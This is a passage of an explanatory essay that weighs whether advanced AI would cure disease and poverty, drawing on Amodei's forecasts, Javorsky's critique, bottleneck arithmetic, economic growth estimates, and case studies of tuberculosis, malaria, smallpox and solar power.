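AI generally does less when its results have to be tested in the physical world, but weather forecasting is an exception. Scientists had already recorded decades of weather, whereas no such record exists for what an untried drug does in the human body. Forecasters can also check a prediction against the actual weather, without paying for an experiment or waiting years for the result. Weather services already had the staff, computers and audience to put a better forecast to use within months.

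The Nigerian schools are another kind of exception, because pupils there benefited measurably without any new discovery. Teachers have long known how to teach English, and the chatbot was a standard product that anyone could use. The pupils had lacked practice and someone to correct them.

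## Whether intelligence is what the problems lack

The third premise of the promise is that disease, poverty and climate change persist mainly because nobody has been clever enough to work out the solution. Open problems in mathematics are like this, since they lack only a proof or disproof that others can check. A cure for cancer needs clever people, but it also needs laboratories, volunteers for trials and years of waiting to see how long those volunteers live. If one of these is the bottleneck, a cleverer machine will not help much until that changes.

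### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves very little. He applies the same idea to intelligence, and wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with any given task, and how soon.

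He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often can't plan one experiment until they have the results of another.
- Need for data: particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
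- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, as Amodei thinks happened to nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and engineers can fit only so many transistors on a chip before it becomes unreliable.

Chaos, for example, limits forecasting in a way that intelligence barely affects. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

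Amodei rejects the idea that a very intelligent machine would solve everything within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the opposite view, that such a machine would add little, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

He expects most of the limits to loosen over time, with physical laws the only exception. An AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals, help build a bigger accelerator, or find cheaper ways to run clinical trials.

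This makes the third premise harder to test. If intelligence can eventually loosen almost any limit, almost any problem persists in some sense for lack of intelligence, even those people could solve today if they agreed to. The premise is useful only with a timescale, and Amodei gives one for biology.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period starts when powerful AI exists, so even if it arrived in 2028, he would expect the full benefits between 2033 and 2038. He describes this AI as a virtual biologist that would not only analyse data but also invent methods, design experiments, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants.

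He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also began as small projects that nobody expected much from, so a lack of money had probably not held them back.

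His other reason is that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system that CRISPR uses, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. A cleverer scientist could not have skipped all of that delay, because biologists spent part of it on experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria. It is also easier to see in hindsight which of the many odd features of bacteria was worth studying.

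Amodei limits his forecast to a tenfold increase because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant objects that he seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but with less effect than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. Progress will be faster than he forecasts if those returns stay high, or slower if they fall sooner than he expects.

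Amodei's forecast for cancer goes further than his general rule. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year and that reductions of 95 per cent or more seem possible. If the 2 per cent trend continued, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress. Amodei does call cancer probably the hardest of the major diseases to eliminate, and he expects some rare kinds to persist.

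### Javorsky's case on cancer

According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Amodei was writing by August 2026 that most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer a deceptive cliché, and that what would work is actually curing it. The physician Emilia Javorsky, who lost a parent to cancer, had already challenged the claim in detail. She directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that opposes a race to superintelligence.

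Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that AI can speed up parts of cancer research but that technology executives have promised far more than the evidence supports. Her summary, *AI vs Cancer summary*, describes the great medical challenges as "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited", not limited by intelligence.

Incentives set the least obvious of the three limits. Javorsky describes American health care as a coordination failure, in which each participant acts sensibly for itself but the result is bad for everyone. For example, a drug whose patent has expired might work against a tumour, but a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of it. The trial would not happen, however intelligent the people involved were.

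She points out that biomedical knowledge has grown exponentially while cancer mortality and the number of new drugs approved in the United States have stayed largely flat. Her claim about mortality seems to contradict Amodei's 2 per cent a year, but the two are probably using different measures. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year, and that number can stay level while the death rate at any given age falls, because the population is growing and getting older. Amodei's measure is better for judging medical progress.

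Even if progress had been flat, there could be two explanations. Scientists may understand enough but be held back by something else, as Javorsky thinks. Or they may have collected more facts than anyone can connect, in which case they need more intelligence, and CRISPR is an example of the kind of connection they miss. Her other evidence is a series of disappointments, including IBM's Watson, Google's health company Calico and 13 years of start-ups using AI to find drugs. These are good reasons to distrust press releases, but they are a poor guide to what an AGI could do, since Watson was much less capable than any leading model of 2026.

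In an interview republished as AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky calls herself "very bullish on AI" if people spend the money on the right kinds of AI and on the real bottlenecks. Her examples are detecting cancer earlier, running trials better, and building a detailed digital model of a patient to find which treatment would suit them.

Javorsky and Amodei both name data and regulation as limits, but they disagree about who will remove them. Amodei expects powerful AI to do much of that work, while Javorsky wants people to reform the system now. Of her three limits, AI seems most likely to loosen the data limit by itself, since a machine that runs experiments also produces data. Changing a regulation or a patent rule requires a decision by people with the authority to make it.

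In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat suggests that the promise to cure cancer has lasted better than broader claims about AGI because most people don't know enough about drug development to see where it might fail. Simple arithmetic helps show where it might.

### How much faster discovery would speed up a drug

Suppose that AI speeds up one part of a process and leaves the rest alone. If that part takes up a share p of the total time, and AI makes it s times as fast, then:

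overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program. It also applies to a drug that takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years of discovery followed by 8 years of trials and approval. Here p is 4/12, or one third. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the overall gain is 1 / (0.667 + 0.033) = 1.43, and the drug arrives after 8.4 years. If discovery becomes instant, p/s is zero, the gain is 1.5, and the drug arrives less than five months sooner than that.

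To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up steps that account for at least 90 per cent of the original time. Amodei's forecast for biology therefore depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

| What changes | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery becomes ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
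| Discovery becomes instant | None | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery becomes instant and trials take half as long | None | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |
| Discovery becomes instant and trials take one year | None | 1 year | 1 year | 12 |

Amodei thinks something close to the last row is possible. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid within nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

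Statistics supports him on the size of trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, whereas one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25.

A smaller trial is quicker to fill, but researchers still have to wait for the drug to work. The Covid trials were quick because the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants caught it within months. To test a pill that prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers might have to give it to healthy people in their sixties and wait perhaps ten years to find out who became ill. To shorten that trial, someone would have to find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei says the same about drugs against ageing, which he thinks need better markers more than anything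 else.

Better candidates would also fail less often. Suppose half of all candidates pass phase 1 trials, 30 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 60 per cent of those pass phase 3. Then 9 per cent pass all three, and a company must start with about 11 candidates for each drug that succeeds. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 90 per cent, the company would need about six.

Each successful drug would still require between five and six phase 2 trials, because candidates would fail in phase 2 as often as before. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate to 60 per cent would halve that number, and the same hospitals and volunteers could then test enough candidates to produce twice as many drugs. So far, AI-designed drugs have done better than others only in phase 1.

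The table also shows only how long one drug takes, not how many arrive. In *The costs of caution*, an online discussion about slowing down AI, one participant argues that medical research often has a bottleneck other than the number of researchers, such as human trials. Another replies that medicine could jump ahead by a century despite such delays. Both can be right, because if AI systems designed a thousand excellent drugs next year, patients might wait eight years for the first one, but the others could arrive at about the same time. The limit would be the number of patients and clinics available for a thousand trials at once.

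### Separate speeds for invention, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to the whole of society in a 2025 essay and a newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to spread as other powerful general-purpose technologies have. They compare it to electricity, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

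In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a technology goes through four stages, each with its own speed limit. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Then companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Next, early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations change their structure, and governments change the law, to make full use of them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that each later stage depends on progress in the earlier ones, and that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

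In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Although the motor worked from the start, the big improvements came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the part of a job AI takes over is often not the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already made that part fast. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Better software would not fix this unless the people in charge managed to install it.

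They also distinguish deployment (making a tool available) from diffusion (people using it for real work). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. But almost a year after OpenAI released its first models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT pick a model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose sharply. The slow adoption was partly due to a fault in the product that the company could fix with one update.

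Altman has come to a similar view. He had expected AI to disrupt businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said on a podcast in August 2026, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". People kept buying from the same companies, he said, and changing behaviour was much harder than "the tech nerds realize". He said he has an agent that could handle his own messages, but he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful one to open, as The Next Web reported. Earlier in the year he had called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow", according to Fortune (2026).

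The head of an AI company has reasons to promote rapid change, so this remark is more convincing than his forecasts. He still sees a benefit in the delay, and said in the same interview that some built-in inertia is "probably a good feature of human society". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) also covered the interview.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the machine, and a better design can't remove them. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

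*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the same forum network as LessWrong, objects that slow early effects don't prove that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but an AGI might. It could write the product, train the staff and advise on the new law, or help start a company that has no old habits to change. This would shorten the later stages, though customers and voters would still decide at their own pace.

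### Two tasks that need each other

Amdahl's law applies to steps that follow one another. In an economy, many kinds of work go on at once and people can partly replace one with another, so economists need a different formula. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily people can make such replacements. When it is high, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another, as butter can replace margarine. When it is well below 1, each input is of little use without the other, as with architects and builders.

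Suppose that an economy has only two tasks, thinking and physical work, which matter equally and have an elasticity of 0.5. If A is the amount of thinking and B the amount of physical work, output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

With A and B both at 1, output is 1. If AI raises A, the amount of thinking, to 10, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82. If thinking becomes unlimited, 1/A falls to zero and output is 2. Perfecting one of the two tasks therefore at most doubles the economy's output.

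The result changes if AI can also control robots that do the physical work. With unlimited thinking, output is 4 if physical work doubles and 20 if it increases tenfold. Once thinking is no longer scarce, output grows in proportion to physical work, so the number of useful robots matters much more than further gains in intelligence.

The cap depends heavily on the elasticity. For two equal tasks, perfecting one raises output by at most 26 per cent if the elasticity is 0.25, but by up to a factor of eight if it is 0.75. If it is 1 or more, there is no cap. Economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore still make very different forecasts because they disagree about the elasticity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that such bottlenecks are largely why economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do.

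### Code written and software released

Software is the best place to look for such a bottleneck, because AI is very good at writing code and websites record each later step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier.

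The study covered three generations of coding tools. The first suggests how to finish a line as the programmer types, the second is an agent that edits files while the programmer watches, and the third is an agent that works alone and hands over the result. With all three, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can use). The number of lines of code rose to about 17 times its earlier level.

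People choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as they get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features. Activity jumped at first but soon returned to normal, whereas the gains from AI lasted for at least 30 weeks. Busy periods therefore probably don't fully explain the gains from AI.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort, such as reviewing changes. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for review. In this model, if code grows by a factor G at one stage, the next stage grows by:

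(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The first kind of tool roughly tripled the lines of code that developers changed (G = 3.28). The formula predicts that the number of files they changed would rise by about 54 per cent, and the actual rise was 51 per cent. Applied to all five later stages, the formula predicts a 9 per cent rise in releases, and the actual rise was 10 per cent. It predicts about the same rise in releases for an infinite amount of code, so writing code had already stopped being the bottleneck.

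Agents exceeded this limit. Those that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20 per cent because they also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving later in the process as AI improves, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

More releases also did not lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have limited time to look for new ones. The study does not show which, and it excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

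This is evidence against the third premise in a field where AI is strongest, but it covers only the tools of 2022 to early 2026. One agent's effect rose sharply when its maker released a better model, so the figures for late 2026 are probably higher.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth vary widely. Several use total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

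In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the lowest estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over within ten years, just under 5 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, which gave a gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. He based the savings figure on early chatbots and left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, which is the main way AGI is supposed to solve humanity's problems. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got a result about ten times as large.

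In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as many tasks that depend on each other, which they call "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at that elasticity even infinitely productive software would add less than 1 per cent to output. If AI became infinitely good at all the thinking work that people can do on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

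These calculations hold everything else fixed. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model under two assumptions about how much faster machines improve than people. The first is that machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster, as they have across American business. The second is that every industry behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

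| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI takes over about 5 per cent of work in ten years and does not speed up science | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Acemoglu's method with different figures | 0.7 percentage points a year added to productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve at their past rate | Growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
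| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as computers have | Growth of almost 10 per cent a year by 2040 |

In the slow case, people in 2060 are only 13 per cent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the result only means that growth would become extremely fast. Even in the fast case, growth takes decades to explode, because machines must first take over the last weak links.

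The tasks left to people limit output more than their number suggests. If machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks and people still did the rest, output would rise by a factor of only 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some work for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

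Their results are preliminary. They estimated how many tasks machines had taken over since 1920 by asking ChatGPT, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If machines actually took over tasks at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their lead over people in American business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6.

The US Congressional Budget Office's forecast is close to Acemoglu's. It expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and to raise output by 1 per cent by 2036 (Fortune, 2026). At the other extreme, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

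Epoch AI's GATE model is optimistic. In it, investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and funds more computing power. The model assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate every task, which would remove all the weak links and make explosive growth possible.

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the harm. Developing a new medicine requires every step to succeed, while someone who wants to cause damage may need to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

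The estimates differ mostly over whether and how soon machines will take over nearly all tasks. That depends on more than intelligence. Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body, although it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment. It might design excellent robots within a week, but people and machines would still have to mine the metal, build the factories and assemble the robots before there were enough of them to wire houses or care for patients at night.

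## Whether solutions would reach people

The fourth premise is that solutions will reach the people who have the problems. Many major problems persist even though somebody already knows how to solve them. Johnstone blames people with money and power for extreme poverty, wars, and the influence of money in politics. In her view, no amount of cleverness will make the rich less greedy, and they would use superintelligence to get more money and control.

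People agree on the goal for some problems on her list but not for others. Almost nobody wants tuberculosis to continue, so the difficulty is paying for treatment and getting it to patients. In a war, each side wants a different ending, so even a perfect adviser could not give both sides what they want.

### Wicked problems and solutionism

A "wicked problem" is one where people disagree about what would count as a solution. The term comes from the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argue that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. Social policies therefore can't be true or false, and social problems have no "definitive and objective answers". They call a problem "tame" if it is clear when it has been solved, as with an equation. The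 mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 were all tame in this sense, however hard they were.

Homelessness, which Newsom suggested AI could solve, is a wicked problem. Someone who blames high rents will want cheaper housing, someone who blames addiction will want more treatment, and a neighbour may just want the tents moved elsewhere. An AI could forecast how many people would sleep outdoors under each plan, but it couldn't calculate whose wishes should count for more. People can still agree on part of a wicked problem, and AI can help with that part. Nearly everyone would welcome fewer deaths on the street in winter, for example.

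In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Evgeny Morozov (2013) uses "solutionism" to mean treating political and moral dilemmas as technical problems. A solutionist might respond to long queues for food aid with an app that lets people book a place. The app could make the wait easier, but families would still not have enough money for food. Schmidt's view that AGI will take care of climate change is also solutionist, because it would have people wait for a discovery instead of arguing about who should cut emissions.

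The interview *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* notes that Morozov's critique is openly polemical. Technology can sometimes remove a dilemma. During the polio epidemics of the early 1950s, some hospitals had to choose which patients would get a scarce breathing machine. The vaccine, introduced in 1955, gradually made that choice unnecessary without anyone settling the moral question. AI could make similar choices unnecessary by ending other shortages.

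### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is a fairer test of the fourth premise than homelessness, because people agree on what success would be. Doctors have been able to cure most cases with drugs since the 1950s, and the standard treatment is now a six-month course of antibiotics. But an estimated 10.6 million people developed the disease in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures summarised in Smith's *WHO report* (2026).

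Tuberculosis treatment succeeds for about 90 per cent of patients whose infection responds to the standard drugs, and it is fairly cheap. *Cost of tuberculosis treatment in low- and middle-income countries* (2020) combines 95 cost estimates from 17 countries. It predicts that six months of treatment costs the health service about $315 in a low-income country, $527 in a lower-middle-income country and $896 in an upper-middle-income one.

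Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million patients in 2025, or 79 per cent of those who fell ill. Some of the other 2.2 million received treatment that nobody reported, but many received none. Treating all 2.2 million at $527 each, the price in lower-middle-income countries, would cost about $1.2 billion, plus the cost of finding them.

The gap is wider for people whose infection resists rifampicin, the most effective of the standard drugs. About 370,000 people developed this form of the disease in 2025, but only 155,333, or 42 per cent, started treatment. Treatment works for about 70 per cent of patients, so it succeeds for about 29 of every 100 people who develop it (0.42 × 0.70). The table compares two ways to raise that number.

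| What changes | Share who start treatment | Share of treatments that succeed | Successes per 100 people who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 70% | 29 |
| Scientists invent a perfect drug | 42% | 100% | 42 |
| Today's drugs reach everyone | 100% | 70% | 70 |

Reaching everyone with today's drugs would help about three times as many additional patients as a perfect drug that reached no more people than now. The estimate in the third row is probably too optimistic, since the patients clinics miss may also be harder to treat.

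The second row may be too pessimistic, because a better treatment can also be easier to deliver. Older courses for resistant tuberculosis could last 18 months or more. Six-month courses made up 18 per cent of these treatments in 2024 and 42 per cent in 2025. A shorter course is easier to finish and lets a clinic treat more people with the same staff.

Patients face costs even when a clinic gives the drugs away, because they have to travel and miss work. Smith reports that in 41 national surveys, an average of 47 per cent of affected households lost more than a fifth of their yearly income to the disease.

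Governments and donors spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, 30 per cent of WHO's target of $22 billion a year by 2027, according to *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). International donors cut their contribution by 14 per cent to $940 million. Total spending still rose by 9 per cent because the affected countries paid more.

These figures only partly support Johnstone. Lack of money is clearly a large part of the problem, and rich countries could easily provide more. But deaths have fallen by 35 per cent since 2015, which would be hard to explain if powerful people were actively preventing a solution. WHO had aimed for a 75 per cent fall by 2025, and the shortfall looks more like neglect.

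### Malaria and smallpox

Malaria shows that a known remedy can stop working. It killed 634,000 people in 2025, 73 per cent of them children under five, according to allAfrica (2026). That was up from 610,000 the year before. Funding is also short. UN News (2025) reported that it was $3.9 billion in 2024, 42 per cent of what was needed.

But more money alone would not be enough. WHO has confirmed that mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the main type of insecticide used on bed nets. Some malaria parasites have lost the gene that rapid tests rely on, and a mosquito that tolerates many insecticides has spread to nine African countries. Researchers will have to develop new insecticides, tests and drugs to keep up, and AI could help design them.

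Smallpox is the best example of a technology ending a disease. Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine in 1796, but smallpox still killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977, 181 years after Jenner's test.

The smallpox campaign depended on organisation as well as the vaccine. Health workers searched village by village for people with the disease and vaccinated everyone around them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the work during the Cold War. Two modest inventions also helped a great deal. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a two-pronged needle was easy to use and used less vaccine per person.

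Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It infected only people, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected someone for years. But tuberculosis bacteria can live for years in someone who feels well, and no existing vaccine reliably protects adults. A good tuberculosis vaccine would be a scientific advance, and after the usual slow trials it might do more to solve the delivery problem than any amount of extra funding for six-month treatments.

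### Solar power and the price of a remedy

The best reply to doubts that solutions would reach people is that AI could make the solutions cheap enough to need little political support. Solar power is a good test of this idea, because the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2020.

Cheap solar panels have spread quickly even where governments did little to promote them. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, largely because homes and businesses wanted to avoid expensive, unreliable grid power. The buyers did not have to care about the climate or agree on climate policy. Solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity that year.

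However, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy reached a record of nearly 38 billion tonnes in 2024. Solar panels generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours that year. A coal plant emits roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating the same electricity from coal would have added about 2 billion tonnes. Solar therefore kept emissions about 5 per cent lower than they would have been, a generous estimate because it assumes that all solar power replaced coal.

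The effect was small partly because demand for energy kept growing. Electricity is also only about a fifth of energy use, and solar panels don't directly replace petrol in a car or coal in a steelworks. Even where they could replace coal power, cheap panels don't always give the owner of a coal plant a reason to close it. Cheap technology is therefore more likely to solve a problem when people only have to adopt it than when they also have to stop using something else.

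Solar power's low price also owed much to political decisions. From 2000, Germany created a market by guaranteeing high payments to people who generated solar power, and China later supported the factories that supplied that market.

A low price doesn't guarantee that medicine reaches patients, either. A full course of drugs for resistant tuberculosis now costs $284, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Historical Drop of DR-TB Treatment Cost Below $300* (2025). The partnership buys drugs in bulk for many countries, and manufacturers compete for the orders. Despite the fall in price, most people with resistant tuberculosis did not start treatment in 2025.

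Drugs make up only about a quarter of the cost of treating ordinary tuberculosis in low-income countries, according to *Trends in the availability and prices of quality-assured tuberculosis drugs* (Kohler, Achar and colleagues, 2024). If AI made these drugs free, the cost of treatment would fall only from $315 to about $236. Kohler and colleagues also found that most ingredients of the standard drugs had become more expensive since 2001, although scientists had known how to make them for decades.

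### AI as help with delivery

AI could reduce the rest of the cost by helping the people who deliver treatment. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful in places with few radiologists. In the Kenyan clinics that worked with OpenAI, a program that warned of possible mistakes reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Both tools make better use of skilled staff, who are often what a poor country's health service lacks most.

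AI can also help with administration. In 2020 Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose poor people for emergency payments, sent by mobile phone. The software helped them find recipients quickly during the pandemic, when a house-to-house survey would have been slow and risky. But it could miss people without phones, and somebody still had to provide the money.

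Persuasion is a less certain benefit. An AI could patiently answer a worried father's questions about a vaccine in his own language, at any hour. But people who campaign against vaccines can use the same technology, so better persuasion would not necessarily increase vaccination. An AGI that could reliably change voters' minds would also be dangerous, even if it were first used to raise money for bed nets.

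### What the companies have promised to share

Company leaders often say that AGI should benefit everyone, but few of their commitments specify who will get what. The largest sum comes from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, when its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth roughly $130 billion. It said it would spend $25 billion, at first on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

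The $25 billion gift is large, but the announcement gave no deadline. Tuberculosis funding in 2025 was $15.4 billion short of the yearly target for 2027, so the gift would close that gap for about 19 months if all of it went to tuberculosis.

In the same reorganisation, OpenAI gave up an older and more specific commitment. From 2019 it had capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and had promised everything above the caps to the non-profit. Returns on ordinary shares are now uncapped. The foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

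Anthropic's commitments depend mostly on its founders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that they have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge could be worth billions of dollars, but the founders decide who benefits.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who fail to do this. Other members of the public cannot sue, including people the company's work might help, such as a tuberculosis patient in Lagos.

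Google DeepMind has already released AlphaFold's valuable protein predictions to everyone for free, under a licence it can't later withdraw. But these predictions are information rather than finished products, and Isomorphic, as a commercial company, will presumably charge for its drugs.

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million, or about $50,000 per clinic, to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda. This is the most specific promise about delivery. It is much smaller than a promise to benefit humanity, but the number of clinics and the date make it easy to check.

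### Who has access to AI

People in richer countries are already much more likely to use AI than people in poorer ones. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25 per cent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14 per cent in the "Global South". The gap had grown slightly since the first half of the year.

Unequal internet access helps to explain this gap. In 2025, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Zuckerberg's plan for a free personal agent would do little for people who can't get online.

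Access to AI doesn't guarantee a benefit, and some Kenyan business owners did worse with an AI adviser. People can also benefit without using AI. A four-year-old with malaria needs a drug and a nurse, whether or not an AI designed the drug. The number of AI users is therefore a poor measure of whether solutions are reaching people, and for malaria, the number of children who die of it is a much better one.

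### Help with problems or finished solutions

Company leaders sometimes talk about AI solving people's problems and sometimes about giving people tools to solve their own. Which one people want probably depends on the problem. The mother of a child with malaria wants the illness gone and has no reason to insist on finding the cure herself, but a pupil who gets an essay from a chatbot hasn't learned to write one.

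The choice matters most for wicked problems. If a city's residents disagree about what housing policy should achieve, an AI that chooses a policy for them settles that disagreement without their consent. It could instead estimate what each plan would cost, explain who would gain or lose, and help people without lawyers make their case. The residents would then decide for themselves, though this would be slower and they might choose badly.

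Taking part is also a burden, and poor people already have to solve many problems that richer people can ignore. Someone in Zurich turns on the tap without organising the neighbours or learning to purify water. A villager without clean water may want the same service, and could reasonably be annoyed to be offered a free AI adviser instead.

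## How expectations of AGI shape investment

The expectation of AGI can have large effects before anyone knows whether it is true. If investors believe that AGI is coming, they give AI companies money to spend on data centres, chips and researchers, which makes AGI somewhat more likely. But if AGI doesn't come, or comes without the profits they expected, investors will lose far more than if fewer people had believed in it.

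### How a promise attracts money

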